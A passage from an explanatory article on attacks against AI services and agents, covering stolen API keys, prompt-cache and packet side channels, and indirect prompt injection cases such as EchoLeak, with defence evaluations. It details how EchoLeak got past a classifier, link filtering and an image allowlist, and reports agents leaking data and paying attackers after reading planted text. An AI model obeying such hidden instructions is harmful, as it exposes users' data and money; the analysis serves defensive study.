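| Shumailov and colleagues | the whole input | energy and time | often 30 times |
| Liu and colleagues | the whole prompt | tokens generated | 6 to 7 times on average |
| Kumar and colleagues | text the model fetches | reasoning tokens | up to 46 times |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | a tool the agent uses | cost per query | up to 658 times |

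These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because some are averages and others are worst cases, and each study started from a different normal workload. All of them come from experiments, and *Clawdrain* (2026), which studies add-on instructions that make agents waste tokens, describes the evidence from real deployments as limited.

### Stolen keys

The losses that victims have reported came from misused API keys, not clever prompts. An API key is a long string of characters that a program sends to identify which account the provider should bill. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests at the owner's expense.

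In February 2026, someone used a stolen key for Google's Gemini to generate text and images. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the key's owner, a small software business that usually spent $180 a month, was billed $82,314 for 48 hours of use and feared bankruptcy. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes the business as a team of three developers in Mexico, who said Google had not offered to reduce the charge. Both reports rely on what one of the developers wrote on Reddit.

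Other owners have described similar thefts on Google's developer forum. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, the owner of a small prototype says that someone spent about $6,000 in roughly 40 minutes on 28 April 2026, through a project nobody had used since the previous November. A client bundle is the code a website sends to visitors' browsers, and anyone who inspects it can find a key the developer has left there. Google's automated systems suspended the project only after the money had been spent.

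*Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* describes a key that Google's Firebase service had created automatically for an Android app, with no restrictions on its use. Somebody used it to make Gemini requests. The same post lists other reported charges of €54,000 in Europe and more than $67,000 in South Korea. All of these are the victims' own accounts, and people who got their money back may have had less reason to post. Still, they show that these thefts happen and that a thief can run up charges much faster than the owner is likely to notice.

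### Limits, and what they cost honest users

The simplest protection for the owner of a key is a spending limit. The developers in Mexico normally spent about $6 a day, so a hard limit of $60 a day would have left them plenty of room and kept the two-day loss to about $120. An email warning is much less useful, because the thief in the April case was spending $150 a minute. Even a hard limit can fail if it depends on billing records that arrive late. At that rate, an hour's delay would cost $9,000. A hard limit can also shut off an honest user's product when it suddenly becomes popular.

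A provider can protect its servers by limiting tokens instead of requests, but nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. Suppose an account may use 100,000 tokens a minute and a single answer may run to 32,000. If the provider reserves the maximum for each request, the account can run only three at a time, even if most of its answers need just 500 tokens. If the provider counts tokens only after each answer is finished, an attacker can start 200 long answers at once and use up to 6.4 million tokens before the limit takes effect. The provider could instead reserve a typical amount and correct it while the model is writing. This would be fairer, but it would sometimes interrupt an honest customer halfway through an answer.

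Capping each answer at 2,000 tokens would reduce the cost of the long request from $1 to 4 cents. But hidden reasoning counts as output, so a model working on a hard problem may reach the cap before it has written anything the customer can see. Kumar and colleagues warn that customers may then pay for an incomplete or empty response. Similarly, a limit on turns may stop an agent before it finishes its task. A limit of forty turns may be far higher than an agent needs to answer an email, but too low for it to repair a large program.

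Developers can also set how much effort some models put into reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the level from the user's question alone, so that text from a stranger's web page can't raise it. This seems sensible for the wholesaler's questions about delivery dates. It would work less well for a short question about a long and difficult contract, because the question doesn't show how much work the contract needs.

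Kumar and colleagues tested three filters designed to detect hidden instructions, and none flagged the decoys, because a puzzle contains no forbidden request. Having another model rewrite the fetched text first removed the effect of a general-purpose decoy, but accuracy was then 50%, compared with 60% when there was no attack. With a decoy tailored to the text, accuracy after rewriting was 40%. All the percentages in that comparison are multiples of ten, which suggests that the researchers used very few questions, so the exact loss is uncertain. Every customer would also have to pay for the rewriting, whether or not anyone was attacking them.

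Queueing can spread delays more fairly. If a server takes work from each account in turn, a customer who submits 1,000 long requests mostly waits behind their own. Honest customers with a lot of work also wait. On a Monday morning, for example, the wholesaler's assistant would answer the weekend's mail more slowly than it could on an idle server. The method also depends on each customer having only one account. It fails against the proxy networks that copiers use, because an attacker with 20,000 accounts would get 20,000 places in the queue.

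### What a shared cache gives away

Much of the text that models read is repeated, such as system prompts and the growing context of an agent. With prompt caching, a provider saves the keys and values for text it has already processed and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. OpenAI takes 90% off the price of cached input for its GPT-5 models, according to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026). With that discount, the input for the 40-turn task described earlier would cost about 47 cents instead of $3.28.

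A cache of earlier prompts saves work only when a new prompt matches a stored one exactly, starting from the first token. Two prompts that differ in their first word gain nothing, even if everything after it is identical. A long match leaves the model less to read, so it begins its answer sooner. This is harmless if each customer has a separate cache, but if customers share one, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text and time the response. A fast answer suggests that somebody has recently sent the same text.

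Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching. In the main test, a "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an "attacker" account then sent a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters. The researchers, who controlled both accounts, compared the response times for 250 such attempts with those for 250 entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if chance alone would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

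The researchers detected caching at eight of the providers in September and October 2024. Seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, shared a cache among all the customers of at least one model. For OpenAI and Azure, this was a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation said. The researchers told the providers in October 2024, and at least five, including OpenAI, made changes before publication.

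The audit showed that an attacker could check a guess at a stranger's prompt, which is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. To reconstruct a prompt, the attacker would have to find each next token among perhaps 100,000 possibilities, and a single mistake would prevent every later match. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and repeating the measurement doesn't help much because the attacker's own guess enters the cache the first time they send it. The researchers think the attack might be more practical against a known template with a few blanks, such as a form that asks for a patient's name.

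Fahey found that an intermediary can bring the problem back after the provider has fixed it. Developers use OpenRouter to reach many companies' models through one account. By default, OpenRouter forwards their requests with its own credentials, so the provider treats them as coming from one organisation and lets them share a cache. In November and December 2025, Fahey's tests showed that Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI kept customers' caches separate when he used them directly, but he found signs of sharing at all three when two accounts went through OpenRouter.

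The evidence varies a lot by provider. Groq's API reports how many tokens came from the cache, so Fahey didn't need to time anything, and it reported a match in every test across accounts. At Fireworks, the average wait fell from 0.428 seconds to 0.386, a small difference but far too consistent to be chance. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests got a match. Fahey had decided in advance to count reported matches as a detection only above 50%, so this result doesn't qualify. It still needs an explanation, because random letters should never match another customer's prompt.

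Fahey's tests support only the conclusion that one OpenRouter customer could use the shared cache to confirm a good guess about another's prompt. He makes a stronger warning, that attackers could reconstruct other people's prompts token by token. He says Gu and colleagues had shown this to be feasible, but they had tried and could not do it in practice.

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which would keep most of the savings because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. A company whose staff all use the same system prompt may prefer to share one cache among them. A provider can also delay fast answers so that they look like slow ones. This would still save computing, but customers would lose the speed. Fahey proposes that intermediaries pass on a separate identifier for each user. In the meantime, OpenRouter's customers can supply their own key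 for each provider, which restored the separation in his tests. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

### Reading the shape of an encrypted conversation

Someone who can watch a customer's internet connection, such as an internet provider, a government or another person on a café's wireless network, may learn something about a conversation without querying the model. Encryption hides the words but adds only a small, constant amount to the length of each message. Chat services usually send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so an observer sees a series of packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text.

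In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used packet sizes to work out the length of each token in an answer, then had a language model write plausible sentences that fitted those lengths. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of filler to each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify only the topic of a conversation, which remains possible even when a service sends several tokens together.

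The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version 100 times to 28 models from different providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the packets' sizes and timing, holding back some wordings for testing.

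They scored each classifier by its precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic), averaged over every level of recall (the share of on-topic conversations that it finds). The best classifier scored more than 97% for 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). A larger experiment with one model suggested that more training data would improve the classifiers.

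These scores come from a collection in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. Real traffic would contain far fewer, so McDonald and Bar Or estimated the results if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper would find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision, meaning that everyone flagged would have asked about money laundering.

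The researchers themselves say that this projection needs caution. To find 20% of the target conversations and be right about half the people flagged, an eavesdropper could raise only one false alarm per 50,000 ordinary conversations. The experiment included fewer than 12,000 ordinary conversations, too few to measure such a low rate. For several models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary conversations would be enough to cause that drop. An eavesdropper can clearly infer the topic of a conversation from its packets, but these data are too limited to show how many innocent people a national surveillance system would flag.

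The researchers tested three defences, each of which hides part of the pattern. Adding random filler lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% for a version of GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% for the same model on OpenAI's servers, though grouping worked much better for most of the other models tested. Adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping tokens makes the text appear slightly jerkier for honest users, and fake packets typically double or triple the traffic.

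A modest loss of accuracy, even to a score of 92.9%, can make the attack far less useful because false alarms are such a serious problem when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or judge that filler probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques, but they expect attackers to improve. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the measurements predate these fixes.

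McDonald and Bar Or recorded only conversations they had started themselves, so their work demonstrates the attack on live services but isn't evidence of a real campaign. A lack of known victims would prove little, because passive eavesdropping leaves no trace in the provider's records, whereas the use of a stolen API key shows up on a bill.

Some products can avoid most of the leak by sending the complete answer in one piece. The wholesaler's assistant could do this without inconveniencing users, since nobody watches it write its replies. An observer would still see how long the answer took and how large it was. According to McDonald and Bar Or, earlier researchers showed that even the total time can reveal which language a model is translating into, because the same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others.

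## How hidden instructions take over AI agents

A stranger can misuse the wholesaler's email assistant by sending it an email with hidden instructions, without needing an account or many queries. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, can do far more harm through an agent than through a chatbot because an agent acts on what it reads.

### One sequence of tokens

The assistant's software joins the developers' instructions, the employee's request and the fetched emails into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, such as the start of the user's turn, but the model processes them like any other token. It uses the whole sequence to score each possible next token. No step in this calculation checks who wrote a sentence or stops a stranger's sentence from influencing a tool call.

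The model treats the parts of its input differently only because developers train it on examples in which it follows the system prompt and the user but ignores orders in fetched text. This training makes it less likely to obey such orders. But ignoring them is a learned tendency, like refusing a request, and an unusual phrasing can defeat it.

Training the model to ignore every request in an email would make the assistant much less useful. If a customer writes "please also send the delivery date to our warehouse", the employee probably wants the assistant to do it. The model therefore has to judge which requests the employee would approve of, and an attacker can write a request that looks like routine business.

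Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attackers can plant instructions in the tools a model uses, as well as in emails. He adds that an attack may not need any input from the user, which would be the case for an assistant that sorts new mail automatically.

### From an email to a leak

Suppose the wholesaler receives an email that looks like an ordinary delivery enquiry. Further down, perhaps in white text on a white background, the sender has added a request to collect the week's orders and send copies to an outside address. When an employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, the software adds this email to the assistant's context with the others.

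If the model treats the hidden request as part of its task, it outputs a tool call to search the mailbox for orders. The software runs the search, because the assistant has permission to search, and adds the customers' names and addresses to the context. The model's next tool call sends them to the stranger. The model then answers the real delivery questions and tells the employee that the mail is done. The employee may never notice the extra message.

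Every program involved has worked as its developers intended. The mail server received two valid commands from an assistant authorized to give them. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

### What decides the damage

This theft was possible because the assistant could read private data, receive text from a stranger, and send information out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same kind of attack wherever a system has all three. The attack would not work on an assistant that sees only public product pages, because it has no private data to leak, or on one that reads only documents written by trusted staff, because a stranger cannot insert instructions.

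The third condition is hard to remove because an agent can send information out in many ways. An agent that can open web pages can leak data through its choice of pages, since a website's owner sees which addresses visitors request. Willison (2026) describes how researchers got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through its web-fetching tool. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and stopped the tool from following links it found in fetched pages. In another case, Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those emails could pass data to an attacker when the user's mail program displayed them.

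Willison's three conditions apply to data theft, and some other attacks don't need all three. An agent that can pay bills or delete files can do serious damage without access to private data. Mayur Sewani, a researcher at the security firm Forcepoint, considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise pages, but a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*.

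Someone still has to act on a false summary, whereas an agent with a command line can carry out a hidden instruction before anyone sees it. A summariser fits Sewani's low-risk category only if it has no way to send information out, and its developers may be wrong in thinking it has none.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions with material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats, had a weakness of this kind. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can put text in those mailboxes by emailing employees. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how his team at the security firm Aim found the weakness.

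The researchers first had to get their email past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. They worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Copilot searches for text related to the employee's question, so the researchers covered many workplace topics in one long email and repeated the instructions under each. A question about any of these topics, such as taking leave, could bring the instructions into Copilot's context.

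Once there, the instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot's software was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed some less common ways of writing them. The researchers used the address of an image because browsers load images without a click.

Microsoft also allowed the browser to load images only from a list of approved sites. The researchers found a Microsoft service on the list that would fetch any address on request, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own systems. They also instructed Copilot never to refer to the email, which kept it out of the sources shown to the employee.

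Aim calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The employee does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public on 11 June, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to take any action, and that nobody had exploited it. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

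EchoLeak was a serious weakness in a widely used product, but it had no known victims. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type, though "real-world" is accurate only in the sense that the product was in real use. Ravia presents the attack as a breakthrough, whereas Willison calls it an extended version of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Aim sold protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how new this one was.

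Two of the weaknesses were ordinary web flaws. Microsoft could correct how Copilot recognised links and stop the approved service from forwarding data, but it could not in the same way correct the model's tendency to follow instructions in a well-worded email. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through the product. Microsoft classed both flaws under the broad category of command injection, but that doesn't show that the new one worked like EchoLeak.

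### The agent findings of summer 2026

In *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) argues that four pieces of research from about ten days in July expose the same flaw. The first concerned Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The extension waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but the security firm Manifold found that it didn't check whether the click came from a person. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar.

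Constantin writes that any extension could do this, but according to The Hacker News (2026), the other extension must already be able to run code on Claude's website. In the default mode, the user also has to approve the forged task, so the danger is greatest for people who have let Claude act without asking. In May, Anthropic had limited outside programs to giving the Claude extension a fixed set of tasks instead of arbitrary prompts. Manifold found that these tasks could still be abused eight versions later.

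A second study, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, covers connectors, the links through which Claude and ChatGPT use other companies' services. Over six weeks of monitoring, a connector somewhere in the two catalogues changed every nine minutes on average, for a total of about 6,700 changes. Some changes gave a connector wider permissions or the ability to write data as well as read it. A company might approve a connector because it can only read, and find later that it can also send, which supplies the missing third part of Willison's combination. The total is a poor measure of how often this happened, because it also includes changes such as new tools and altered inputs. PromptArmor sells security services to companies that use these products.

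According to Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), one of the other two studies involved false instructions that an agent saves in its long-term memory, and the other used a small number of poisoned examples to teach a model to write insecure code. Constantin's claim of a single flaw is therefore too simple. A forged click is a conventional software bug, and a connector can gain permissions without any attacker. But all these problems become more serious as people connect agents to more of their data and accounts.

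A demonstration in August by the security firm Zenity was closer to the wholesaler's case. Zenity sent one prepared email to a user of Claude in Chrome, who then asked the agent to summarise their inbox. According to Notebookcheck, the agent leaked the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode in which Claude asks before acting. The demonstration proves that such a takeover was possible, but not how often one would succeed.

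### What people plant on the open web

Criminals could use the same technique on any agent that browses the web, so researchers have searched for pages with planted instructions. In the broadest search, published in April 2026, Google used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each contain two to three billion web pages. Google's software first looked for well-known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Its Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

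Most of the initial matches were harmless, because researchers and teachers quote such phrases when they write about prompt injection. Among the real attempts, Google found pranks that changed an assistant's tone and businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one directed them to a page that never finishes loading. A few passages were meant to steal data, and others contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It also saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published the year before.

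The number of malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives only the percentage, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, and web crawls don't reach private email. Searching for known phrases could easily miss a web page with text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI and gave its orders as if to a person. The study is good evidence that people are experimenting, but it can't show that skilled attackers are rare.

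Forcepoint collected ten planted texts from the web. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, one was intended to make an assistant credit a particular person with the page's content and recommend him for consulting work. Others were meant to delete files or obtain secret API keys. The most detailed contained a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and complete payment instructions. Sewani concluded from this detail that its author meant it for immediate use. That may be right, but the detail does not show whether any agent ever paid.

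Zscaler, another security firm, went further and tested what models would do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler found. Both used search-engine tricks to make agents more likely to visit their sites. One site imitated the documentation of a programming library and contained hidden text instructing agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and presented itself as the authoritative version.

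Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites, using 26 different models. With four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, the agent made the payment. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the false DeBank site as genuine, but neither made this mistake when the agent could compare the site with the real one. Zscaler ran the tests in a sandbox, a closed test environment, so the four payments show that the trap can work but not whether it has caught anyone.

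A planted text can cause a loss of money or data only if an agent visits the page, the model follows the text, and the agent has the necessary tool and permission to use it. If each of these three conditions were met independently 10% of the time, one text in 1,000 would succeed. Google and Forcepoint found planted texts on web pages, while Zscaler made agents visit such pages and gave them the tools, to measure how often the models followed the text. None of them confirmed a theft from a real user.

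### How often attacks succeed

Developers publish success rates for such attacks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt on a graphical desktop succeeded 17.8% of the time.

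By July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. TechFeed describes a broader test that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan, UK AISI and its American counterpart. It covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and desktop use, with 1,130 attack patterns chosen because they work widely. Anthropic retired the previous test because Claude models had done so well on it.

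The newest independent comparison is a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, Anthropic's models were close behind, and an open Nvidia model did worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

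| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical desktop, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical desktop, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, tools and desktop | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, tools and desktop | 15 | 5.5% |
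| Claude Opus 5 | coding, tools and desktop | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | coding, tools and desktop | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large to be an accident of the test, and it matters to the wholesaler because it chooses its assistant's model. Small differences between rows are less informative. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini, for example, come from separate publications, so they don't show which model is safer. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also develops tests with the companies whose models it ranks, including Nvidia, whose model came last.

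### Attempts and targets

The rate per attempt is the share of attacks that succeed. The rate per target is the share of targets on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker sends 15 emails to each of ten assistants, and three of the 150 emails succeed. The rate per attempt is 2%. The rate per target is 10% if all three emails worked on the same assistant, and 30% if they worked on three different ones.

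Published attack success rates can be confusing, even for the same model. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. In a Gray Swan test of the model, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differed in setting, safeguards and what they counted. Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of attacks that worked. If the attacker used all 100 in every environment, a rate of 1.4% means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. Those successes could be concentrated in a few weak environments or spread across nearly all of them.

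As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance, because some targets are much harder than others. If each Gray Swan attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, instead of 63%. Even on the desktop, where one attempt in six worked against Opus 4.6, about a fifth of the attacks failed after 200 attempts.

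The success rate that matters depends on the attacker. At 0.2% per attempt, someone who emails a million different assistants once each would take control of about 2,000. Someone who wants the wholesaler's data in particular can keep writing to the same inbox, so the wholesaler's risk depends on the success rate after many attempts. Both rates apply only if the attacks are as good as those in the test and the assistants have no other protection.

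Many system cards don't allow such a comparison. In a June 2026 survey of the four main American developers, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection test for Gemini 3. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect injection. That result would be excellent if attackers had 200 attempts at each target, but much weaker if they had only one.

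### What a score of zero means

A success rate of zero depends on which attacks the testers tried. The 129 browser scenarios are not a random sample of the attacks an agent might face, because attackers look for ones the testers left out. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

This happened with Claude Code, which has a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts. He made too few attempts to establish a precise rate, but enough to show that the true rate for his attack was far from zero.

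Agents in real companies also work on longer tasks than most tests include, and those tasks involve more documents where an instruction could be hidden. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's tracker has since recorded a 2.5% success rate against the same model within 15 attempts.

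## Defences against hidden instructions

Developers can make a model less likely to obey instructions hidden in an email or a web page. They can also assume that it will sometimes obey them, and limit what it can do when that happens. The first approach is easier because it leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

### Marking untrusted text

The assistant's software can identify which parts of the context came from a stranger, and "spotlighting" marks those parts for the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the fetched text, and the system prompt instructs the model never to obey anything between the symbols. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so "when will it arrive" becomes "when^will^it^arrive". Encoding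 converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

Researchers at Microsoft wrote 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When asked to summarise the documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction more than half the time. Delimiters halved that rate, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed mostly well.

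An attacker who learns the delimiter can put a copy of it in the email, so that the text after it seems to lie outside the marked block. Datamarking is harder to imitate, but the model must still be able to understand the email, including any instruction hidden in it. Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the markers work more by disrupting familiar attacks than by helping the model distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and an attacker can look for a phrasing that still works with the markers inserted.

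### Training a priority among instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the language models of its time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. It proposes training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. For the wholesaler's assistant, the developers' system prompt would outrank the employee's instructions, which would outrank any instructions in an email.

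Developers use invented conflicts to teach models which instructions take priority. For example, the system prompt might forbid refunds while an email the model fetches tells it to issue one. Training makes the model more likely to ignore the instruction in the email. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training method goes beyond three or four levels of privilege or teaches the model that some violations are worse than others.

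This training relies on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which a tool's output imitates the markers of a more privileged message. The model then gives the stranger's text extra weight, as its developers trained it to. The hierarchy also gives the model little guidance on an email that conflicts with no other instruction, such as one whose request looks like another step in the employee's task.

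Even simple attacks can get through. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4o mini, which had this kind of training. Existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 is complete success.

### Detectors

A detector checks the fetched text separately and blocks it if it seems to contain an injection. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, much like jailbreak filters. Detecting injections is harder than detecting spam, because a hidden instruction can look just like a customer's routine request.

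Some detectors look for an injection's effects instead of its wording. One called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the fetched text probably caused it. MELON misses hidden instructions that take effect only during the real task.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many of these defences looked almost perfect when first published. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Some were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence.

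The automated attacks, like the searches for jailbreaks, use the result of each attempt to write the next one. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts. In another, reinforcement learning trains the attacking model.

To test agents, the researchers used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work such as handling email and booking travel. The table gives their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard text supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per case.

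| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | marks text by source | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the fetched text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
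| MELON | compares two runs | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent finished only about half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Training the model to resist attacks did no better. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama trained to ignore injected orders, was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for the adaptive search. Across the 12 defences, adaptive attacks usually succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported rates were mostly near zero.

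The result for spotlighting is less damning than it looks, because Nasr and colleagues describe a version based on delimiters, which Hines and colleagues themselves advise against. Datamarking and encoding might have done better, though the study gives no reason to think they would have stopped a determined search.

The attacker in these tests also had more feedback than a stranger emailing the wholesaler would get. After each attempt, the search received the agent's output and, for the detectors, a confidence score. With this feedback, it typically needed between 13 and 46 queries to first succeed against Gemini. The stranger would see at most a reply, but could practise on an account of their own.

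### What the human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This compares one run of an automated search with the attempts of many people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two. Attacks on some models also rarely succeeded. With spotlighting, fewer than 1% of the texts submitted against GPT-5 Mini worked, but someone needed to find only one that did. The contest is good evidence that a defence that withstands automated testing may still fail against people, and weaker evidence that a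 typical attacker would break it.

### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

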